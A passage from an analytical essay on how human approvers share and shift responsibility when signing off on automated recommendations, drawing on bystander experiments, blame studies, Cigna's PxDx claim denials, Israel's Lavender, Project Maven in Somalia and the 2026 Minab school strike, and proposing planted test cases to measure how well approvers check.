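To test this, Darley and Latané put each student alone in a small room, supposedly to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and when his turn came again he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student in the room could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. Darley and Latané timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

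| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought nobody else could hear the seizure eventually reported it, compared with 62% of those who thought four other people could hear it. Students who had not reported it within three minutes never did.

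Darley and Latané suggest that the other listeners spread both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and that each student could assume someone else had already acted. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because all three would slow reporting. Many of the students who stayed silent had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Students in the larger groups said afterwards that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did. The reporting rates suggest otherwise, so people may not notice their own diffusion of responsibility.

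With more listeners, the victim may have been about as likely to get help, but it would have come later. If each of five listeners independently has the 31% chance of helping shown in the table, at least one of them helps 84% of the time, compared with 85% for a single listener. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had reported the seizure, but none of those who believed four others were listening had. A similar delay would matter when an approver has ninety seconds per entry, because a colleague's check is useless if it comes too late.

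*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, on average by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, when the perpetrator was present, and when the bystanders knew each other. Fischer and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in dangerous emergencies to people recognising them faster and becoming more agitated. An outdated entry in a list of forty is harder to recognise as a problem, because the warehouse looks just like a real fuel depot on the screen.

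The effect may also depend on who the others are. In one version of the seizure experiment, the other listener said he was a premedical student who had worked in emergency wards. All five students tested with him still reported the seizure in time, although five is a very small sample. By contrast, *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* (2024) reports that people were less willing to act when they noticed someone more competent nearby. Approvers have a similar reason to hold back when they believe that a specialist and an accurate model have already examined an entry.

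Other witnesses seem to discourage some kinds of help more than others. In *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026), people were less inclined to call the police or help the victim when there were other witnesses, but no less inclined to ask someone else for help.

### How an approver differs from a silent bystander

An approver who does nothing prevents the strike and so protects the people in the warehouse, whereas a bystander who does nothing lets the emergency continue. The approver also has an assigned duty and puts their name on the decision, while Darley and Latané's students were anonymous and nobody had made them responsible for the victim. Both differences should make an approver less likely to leave the job to others.

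However, this protection covers the signature but not the check behind it. An approver deciding whether to telephone the data maintainer is still a bystander in a volunteer's dilemma, and has a better reason than the students did to assume that somebody has acted, because the reviewer has passed the entry.

### What people feel when they decide with a machine

Researchers can ask people how responsible they feel, measure that feeling indirectly, or observe what people do. These methods may produce different results, as they did for the students who denied that other listeners had affected them.

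#### Self-reports

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, summarise evidence from 2024 that people feel the same degree of shared responsibility whether an AI or a human advises them. They also cite work finding that experienced managers preferred human advisers to algorithms when they wanted to share responsibility for a decision. These managers apparently did not expect an algorithm to take much of the responsibility off them.

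*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) argues that users may nevertheless be too quick to offload responsibility onto AI, telling themselves that "the system decided" and following it without scrutiny. This is plausible when a system seems authoritative, but it is a philosophical argument about what users might do. The 2024 self-reports don't settle whether users do this, because they compare AI advice with human advice, and an approver could feel less responsible with any adviser than without one.

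#### Implicit measures

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. People asked about it directly may say whatever makes them look good, so researchers often measure it indirectly by having people press a key, hear a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimate the interval. People tend to judge the interval shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. But an approver may feel in full control of a mouse click and still feel little responsibility for an explosion several hours later.

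Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), two of whom work at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, warn in their editorial *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* that autonomous systems can shift responsibility. They cite a 2012 paper on automation and the sense of control, and three 2025 papers that they co-authored. One of the 2025 papers is about decisions on whether to fire, and another is about time limits on moral decisions made with an AI.

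#### Behaviour

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a field study, shows how readily future officers follow a machine's advice on a life-and-death decision. In the study, 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command post, 41 with a humanoid robot as their assistant and 21 with a person. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Saving all the soldiers would kill about 4 million civilians, while saving all the civilians would kill about 6 million soldiers.

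The cadets chose once on their own and again after the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths. About half changed their answer, 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the person. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

The two groups look alike, but with so few cadets the true shares could differ by 20 percentage points or more. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. Above all, changing an answer does not show that a cadet felt less responsible for it. A conscientious officer might reconsider because the advice contained a good argument. The cadets' explanations mentioned outcomes and the duty to protect as well as trust in their teammate.

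### How observers punish people who follow advice

Leib and colleagues studied the same situation from an observer's perspective, with real money. They asked 51 people to write advice about a choice, and had GPT-4 write advice under comparable instructions. Another 60 people then made the choice, either taking 100 points for themselves and leaving nothing to a charity, or taking 60 and giving the charity 40. Some had read advice to be selfish, some advice to be generous, and some no advice.

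The main participants were 633 evaluators, a representative sample of Americans. Each received 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The evaluators made a punishment decision for every combination of advice and choice, knowing whether the advice came from a person or an AI but not its exact words. Leib and colleagues randomly selected a tenth of the evaluators and carried out one punishment decision from each. After each punishment decision, the evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser).

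| Selfish decision-maker's advice | Points spent on punishment | Adviser's share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | – |
| Be selfish, from a human | 4.35 | 37.8 |
| Be selfish, from an AI | 4.33 | 35.7 |
| Be generous, from a human | 6.21 | 15.9 |
| Be generous, from an AI | 6.03 | 16.6 |

Bad advice reduced the punishment for selfishness by about a fifth, and ignoring good advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to the punishment, but it made a small difference to responsibility. Human advisers received two points more responsibility than AI advisers for bad advice, and 2.6 points more for good advice that people followed. The source of the advice explained less than half a percent of the variation in these answers, and Leib and colleagues describe this part of their study as exploratory.

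They discuss several reasons why responsibility shifted but punishment did not. Evaluators may not have wanted to pay for more punishment, or may have given answers that sounded right. The responsibility question also made evaluators think about the adviser, while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker.

The simplest explanation, which Leib and colleagues also mention, is that the shift in responsibility was too small to affect punishment measurably. Responsibility differed by 22 points and punishment by 1.9 between following and defying human advice. At that rate, two points of responsibility correspond to less than 0.2 points of punishment, which the experiment could not detect because its margin of error was about 0.3 points. The evaluators' responsibility ratings may therefore be consistent with the punishments they chose.

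For approvers, the content of the advice matters more than its source. An approver who follows a bad recommendation can expect some leniency, while one who overrules a good recommendation can expect extra blame. Evaluators even spent slightly more points punishing generous people who had ignored a human's selfish advice (2.24) than generous people who had received no advice (1.92). If superiors react the same way, an approver who wants to avoid punishment has reason to agree with the system when in doubt.

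The comparison is limited because the selfish decision-makers knew what they were doing and gained from it, whereas an approver who mistakes a food warehouse for a military target gains nothing from bombing it. The advice in the experiment also told people what to value, while a targeting system gives them information they may be unable to check.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, in which a human takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

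In the warehouse case, if the strike is blamed on the approver, the vendor does not have to redesign the screen and the commander does not have to explain the pace. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* makes a related objection to blaming commanders. In its example, a drone clears a room ahead of soldiers and decides in a split second that someone inside is a combatant. The commander will rarely be able to judge whether the drone is right and stop it in time, so holding the commander fully responsible would be unfair.

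Elish's argument draws on the history of accidents, but an experiment is needed to show how often people would blame the human in the same situation without an AI.

### Does working with an AI attract blame?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read about a bank employee who processes loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation finds that the team has done something wrong but does not identify which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee. In some versions, participants were asked to imagine being the employee.

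| The team's mistake | Employee | Employee's share beside an AI | Employee's share beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial records | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that customers could not repay | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending, in a later experiment | The participant | 56 | 45 |
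| Discriminatory lending, in a later experiment | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the employee worked alongside an AI, by 7 to 14 points. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, meaning how freely each team member seems able to act. People see an AI as restricted by its instructions and role, so they think the human was the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision. In the experiment with falsified records and wrong file numbers, participants rated the employee as more autonomous when working with an AI than with a human colleague, and this difference statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect on responsibility. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but neither this belief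 nor a feeling that AI threatened their worth at work explained their answers.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. None of the experiments varied the AI's autonomy, and participants rated it only after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answers. The experiments all concern bank loans, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance.

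The scale could mislead because any responsibility not assigned to the AI must go to the employee. An employee's share can therefore rise from 51 to 65 even if nobody is angrier with them. The averages also don't show how much people disagreed. In the falsified-records case, answers varied about twice as much when the teammate was an AI, which suggests that many people split responsibility about evenly between two humans but had no such shared rule for a human and a machine.

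These results support only part of Elish's account. People shift responsibility towards the human even when no company encourages them to. But according to Nyilasy and colleagues, they do this because they think the human was free to act otherwise, whereas a moral crumple zone exists only if the human had little control. The experiments did not specify how much control the employee had. If observers assume that any human working beside a machine could have stopped it, they will misjudge some approvers, such as one who had ninety seconds and could not see the record, though the assumption will be correct for others.

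The effect may also be smaller for a sign-off than for a joint task. Leib and colleagues found a shift of only two or three points in the same direction in an experiment where one party clearly advised and the other clearly decided. An approver's role is much closer to that arrangement than to two teammates processing loans together, because giving approval identifies the approver as the one who decided, whoever made the recommendation.

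The way a technology is described can also affect whom people hold responsible. Lo Bue and colleagues summarise an experiment by Petersen and Almor, who described a harmful system either as an agent ("Dr. AI advised") or as a tool that someone had used to give advice. The wording significantly changed how people assigned responsibility, especially people with little experience of such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues worry that describing AI as an agent may shift responsibility from developers and organisations to users and the systems themselves. Wording may therefore matter in a parliamentary inquiry, whose members are likely to have less experience with targeting software than the firm that describes it to them.

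### Whom the public blames for an unlawful strike

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) based a survey of 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) on Sparrow's story of the bombed prisoners. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Half the participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the other half that it was EMEX2, an AI able to make its own decisions.

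Participants answered on a scale from 1 (not responsible at all) to 7 (completely responsible). One question was "To what extent do you consider General Smith (who deployed EMEX2) morally responsible" for the soldiers' deaths. Participants answered separate questions about causal responsibility so that they would not confuse it with moral responsibility.

In all three countries, people held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent Woods, by a moderate to fairly large 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but in the United States and Germany they still rated its responsibility above the middle of the scale. Philosophers who argue about responsibility gaps mostly agree that blaming a machine makes no sense, but many members of the public evidently disagree.

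Unlike the scale for bank employees, these questions allowed people to blame both parties more or both less. But the average blame for the general and the pilot together did not differ significantly between the AI pilot and the human pilot. People seem to have treated responsibility as a roughly fixed amount and moved part of it from the AI to the general.

People held General Smith less responsible for the AI's crime than they held Woods for his own, so the general did not take over all of the responsibility. Kneer and Christen also mention a 2022 study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person. The two studies measured different things, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the higher ratings for General Smith, since a person may call a general responsible without wanting to punish him more.

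Kneer and Christen's story has no approver between the commander and the machine. In the warehouse case, the public might move the AI's share of the blame to the approver and spare the commander. Officers might also judge differently from the public, because they know how little a commander can check and what the rules require of each rank.

### Feeling less responsible and receiving more blame

An approver who relies on the reviewer, the model and the commander may feel only partly responsible for a strike, then discover that everyone else considers them mainly responsible. A weak sense of responsibility makes mistakes more likely, and unexpected blame comes too late to prevent them.

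Of these experiments, only Nyilasy and colleagues' last one measured both how responsible people feel and how responsible others hold them. About half of its 601 participants imagined being an employee, and the rest judged an employee called Jo. When the employee worked with an AI, participants gave themselves about 8 points less responsibility than others gave Jo. The gap was similar with a human colleague, at about 10 points, so it seems to reflect the usual tendency to judge ourselves more kindly. Working with an AI raised the responsibility participants gave themselves as much as it raised the responsibility others gave Jo.

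This result counts against a simple version of the worry, in which AI makes people feel less responsible while others hold them more responsible. But it is weak evidence of what an approver feels when signing, because the participants only imagined their job and answered after learning that the team had done something wrong. The harm from diffusion of responsibility happens before that point, so an approver could rely on the reviewer when signing and still sincerely accept the blame at an inquiry a year later.

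A better test would give people real recommendations to approve against a deadline, record whether they open the evidence, and ask after each approval how responsible they feel. Other participants would then see the logs and judge the same decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that observers might shift blame away from the human if they learn that procedures restricted what the human could do. Telling only half of the observers that the approver had ninety seconds would show whether they take the time limit into account.

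## Records of approvals in deployed systems

Organisations that use decision-support systems can record how long each approval took, how often approvers rejected a recommendation, and sometimes what happened afterwards. They seldom publish these records, so most public knowledge comes from leaked documents, anonymous insiders and casualty counts by outside groups. The cases of an American health insurer, the Israeli army and early US use of Maven show what each kind of evidence can establish.

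### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, reviews some claims with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in a 2023 investigation. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim is for a test or procedure that isn't listed for the patient's illness, the system marks it for denial, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI model, but the doctor's position is similar to the warehouse approver's.

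According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..." Every month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

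Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and apparently nobody had read these files beforehand. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. In the usual process, a nurse screens a claim before a doctor reviews it, and a denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for cheap tests had cost Cigna less than denying them. PxDx lowered the cost of a denial enough to make it worthwhile. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

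Muney defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. A doctor's check mattered because the list could be wrong, as it was about Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer found that the test had been necessary.

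Appeals like his reveal some mistakes, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, or 15,000 appeals from 300,000 denials. If half of them succeeded, Cigna would learn of 7,500 mistakes but not how many of the other 285,000 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but many others may pay a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so the 300,000 denials could be a small fraction of the claims it processed or most of them.

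Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna's lawyers called the article "misleading and inflammatory" (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed because Cigna's terms require a doctor to evaluate whether care is needed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them (Bloomberg Law, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). At this stage a judge mostly assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't confirm the 1.2-second figure.

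Drozd did settle one factual question in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), finding that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim reviewed by PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had no such letters. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this. Even people who sue over an automated system may therefore be unable to tell whether it handled their case.

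In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions about the plaintiffs broke federal benefits law. By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to file their argument for a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses. The California trial is currently scheduled for November 2027.

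### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, on an Israeli military system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day.

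According to these officers, approvers only had to check that a suspected junior militant was a man, since the armed groups have no women in such roles. The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Some were listed because they shared a militant's name or had a phone that once belonged to one. Giving approvers more time would not catch these mistakes if they still checked only that the target was male.

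The 10% figure also describes Lavender's output before anyone reviewed it. The officers did not say how many of the wrong names the approvers refused, so we can't tell how well the review caught mistakes.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. If analysts did this, 20 seconds could have been enough for a final look at a file that someone else had examined for hours. Abraham's sources said that the army had dropped such checks for junior militants.

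In its reply, the military confirmed that the database exists and that analysts had access to it. About a week after Abraham's article, the Guardian reported on a February 2023 video in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find Hamas members during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. The officer's description is hard to reconcile with a broad denial that the military uses AI to identify militants, although the officer also said that people make the decisions. The figures of 20 seconds and 10%, and the claim of a single check, still rest on the anonymous officers' accounts because the army hasn't published its approval logs.

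### Civilian deaths before and after Maven in Somalia

Researchers who can't see an approval log can still count what happened afterwards. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) does this for Project Maven, the US military programme behind the Maven Smart System. It was published in November 2026 by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, and compares the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Maven's early models searched drone video for people and vehicles. The first three rows below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

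| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to more deaths per strike. Maven may still have contributed to those 35 deaths, because one of its aims was to find more targets and speed up strikes. The rise from 1 in 7 strikes to 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance, since the counts are only about 9 out of 64 and 31 out of 153.

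The rules for strikes had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty before a strike. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that lower-ranking commanders could now authorise strikes and that the standard of certainty about civilian casualties fell. A participant quoted in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* remembered "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes." In 2019, officials at US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, instead attributed the rise in strikes to Somali partners who had become more capable and were helping to develop more targets.

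The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) gives AFRICOM's count as 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in the first months of 2019. These numbers were already rising from year to year, and they give no reason to attribute the rise to Maven rather than to the new rules or Somalia's stronger forces. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not would be more informative, but the US military keeps secret how many of its strikes Maven aided, as Shabibi (2026) notes about Iraq and Syria in *Maven's dawn*.

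Shabibi claims that there is no evidence to support Maven's advocates, who say it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He doesn't claim to have shown that Maven caused the deaths. His conclusion is fair, but the same data could not rule out a modest benefit, because the looser rules could have hidden a slight improvement in the safety of each strike.

The death counts are uncertain too. In February 2020, Airwars estimated that US strikes had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while AFRICOM acknowledged two. The 2026 analysis gives a minimum of 104 for four of those years, so Airwars has presumably added deaths as it assessed more reports. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that the military might count more of the civilians it killed as combatants under the relaxed standards.

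Shabibi's article contains no response from the Pentagon. When asked for comment, Palantir said Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war." Outsiders will find it even harder to judge more recent strikes. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025 and launched at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

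### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her 2026 book *Project Maven* that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. All these figures predate Maven's use in the 2026 Iran campaign.

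A single percentage also leaves out how many of the model's detections are wrong, which is what an approver most needs to know. Suppose a model looks for 100 tanks, finds 60, and mistakes 20 tractors for tanks. It has found 60% of the tanks, but a quarter of the vehicles on the approver's screen are tractors. Another model could find the same 60 tanks with no false alarms, and an approver should treat the two models' recommendations very differently.

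Even a system that recognised vehicles perfectly would not show who was inside them. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. According to Barakat, the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the attack was a mistake, but a test of detection accuracy would still count Maven's detection as a success.

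### Rubber stamp or last step?

Approval-screen logs can look identical whether or not an office is rubber-stamping a model's recommendations. In two hypothetical army offices, approvers take 20 seconds per target and approve 95% of them. In the first office, three analysts have spent a day on each file and rejected most of the candidates before the approver sees the list. In the second, which is rubber-stamping, the list comes straight from the model.

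A short approval time does limit what the approver could have checked personally. The warehouse approver could not have telephoned the data maintainer in 20 seconds. An organisation that defends such fast approvals should therefore be able to name who did the checking earlier and show what that person looked at. Muney's statement makes this defence difficult for Cigna. The Israeli army says its analysts did the checking, so their records would be the best evidence about Lavender.

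Long review times don't prove careful checking, and approval rates are also ambiguous. An approver might accept 99% of recommendations because the system is excellent or because the approver never checks them. A high refusal rate is reassuring only if the approver refuses the bad recommendations.

The Cigna, Lavender and Maven records do not include the share of wrong recommendations that people catch. Researchers can measure this in experiments because they know in advance which advice is wrong, but nobody knows this at the time in a working system. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which human overseers made the correct intervention only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals ahead of the principles they were supposed to uphold.

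An organisation could recheck a random sample of past approvals without time pressure. This is useful, but it takes a lot of work when mistakes are rare. If 1% of approved recommendations are wrong, an army that spends twenty minutes rechecking each of 1,000 approvals would need more than 330 hours to find about ten mistakes. The rechecking team could also miss a mistake by trusting the same outdated record that misled the approver.

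### Planting mistakes to see who catches them

Yin and colleagues proposed planted errors as a way to pay people for checking. An organisation can also use them to measure how well approvers check, by counting how many of the errors they refuse. It should also include recommendations it knows to be right, because otherwise an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score.

The following invented table compares three offices that each review 1,000 real recommendations, with 100 wrong and 100 correct test cases mixed in.

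| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time per recommendation | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Real recommendations refused (of 1,000) | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong test cases refused (of 100) | 80 | 6 | 16 |
| Correct test cases refused (of 100) | 1 | 5 | 15 |

Only A can tell good recommendations from bad ones. B and C refuse wrong test cases barely more often than correct ones, so C's long reviews and many refusals achieve almost nothing. Without the last two rows, A and B would look the same and C would look the most careful.

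The test cases also let us estimate how many of A's real recommendations were wrong. Let h be the share of wrong recommendations that an office refuses, f the share of correct ones it refuses, and p the unknown share of real recommendations that are wrong. The office's overall refusal rate is then

r = p × h + (1 − p) × f

which gives

p = (r − f) / (h − f)

For office A, this is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 5%. About 51 of its 1,000 real recommendations were therefore wrong, and it approved about ten of them. The formula gives no reliable estimate for B and C, because h and f are so close that a few chance refusals would greatly change the result. But if B received recommendations of the same quality as A, it approved about 48 of the 51 wrong ones.

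Airports have tested screeners with planted threats since the 1990s. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a fictional image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag. It then displays a message identifying the image as a test, whether the screener reported it or missed it. Supervisors get a record of how many fictional threats each screener found, which a count of bags per hour doesn't show. The tests may also keep screeners alert, since they see threats far more often than they otherwise would.

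Cigna could copy this method fairly easily by adding claims that independent doctors have already judged valid to a batch of 50, and having the software withhold the denial letters for those claims. A doctor who signed the whole batch in ten seconds would wrongly deny every added claim. Planting mistakes in a live target list would be dangerous, so an army could run the test on a copy of an old list, but approvers who knew it was an exercise would probably check more carefully than usual.

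If an army planted only duplicates and hospitals as tests, the reviewers in the warehouse case might catch them all and still miss every outdated record. To test for outdated records, the army could take a former depot that it knows is now a civilian building and put the old entry back on the list. It would need to replace these test entries regularly, because reviewers talk to each other.

Scoring individual approvers reliably takes many test cases. An approver who catches 16 out of 20 has a score of 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. An army would therefore have to collect results for some time before it could compare or punish individual approvers, but it could learn much sooner whether an office as a whole catches almost nothing.

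## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. As in the invented warehouse case, a military database still listed the building by its former use, as part of the compound.

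Counts of the dead range from about 150 to at least 175. In April, the prosecutor in Minab announced 156 deaths, including 120 pupils, and a United Nations (UN) fact-finding mission cited these figures in September, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, a Vietnamese news report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story from October, gives more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Three more pupils are missing and presumed dead, which may explain the difference between 120 and 123. Figures from the first weeks are higher. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster,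 still used 168 in July in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). The prosecutor's count is probably the most reliable because it followed weeks of work to identify the bodies, although it comes from an official of a government at war with the United States.

### Public evidence and anonymous officials

The school was easy to find. Commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the military area by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures a year later, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper summarising a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

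There is also good public evidence that US forces fired the missiles. Zee News, another Indian outlet, reported that weapons analysts had identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, said preliminary findings had "correlated" it with US forces. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

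Almost everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from anonymous sources. The New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary findings in March, CNN reported in July that commanders had bypassed warnings, and Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials for its September investigation. All three describe outdated intelligence, but they may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent accounts. Officials who worked on the inquiry have seen its evidence, but some may want to protect a colleague or an agency.

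### The record that nobody corrected

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. Others later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

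It is unclear what the analyst wrote. The Decoder's headline describes a note saying that the building was a school. Bloomberg's sources referred more cautiously to observations about changes to the site, and a July letter to the defence secretary, published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), mentions an analyst who raised concerns about the accuracy of the assessment. A note about new walls would have given later readers a reason to check the site again, but the word "school" should have taken the building off every target list. Either way, the analyst did more than the data maintainer in the warehouse case, who gave no warning. Nobody has published the analyst's name or account, so we don't know whether they realised that the note would go no further.

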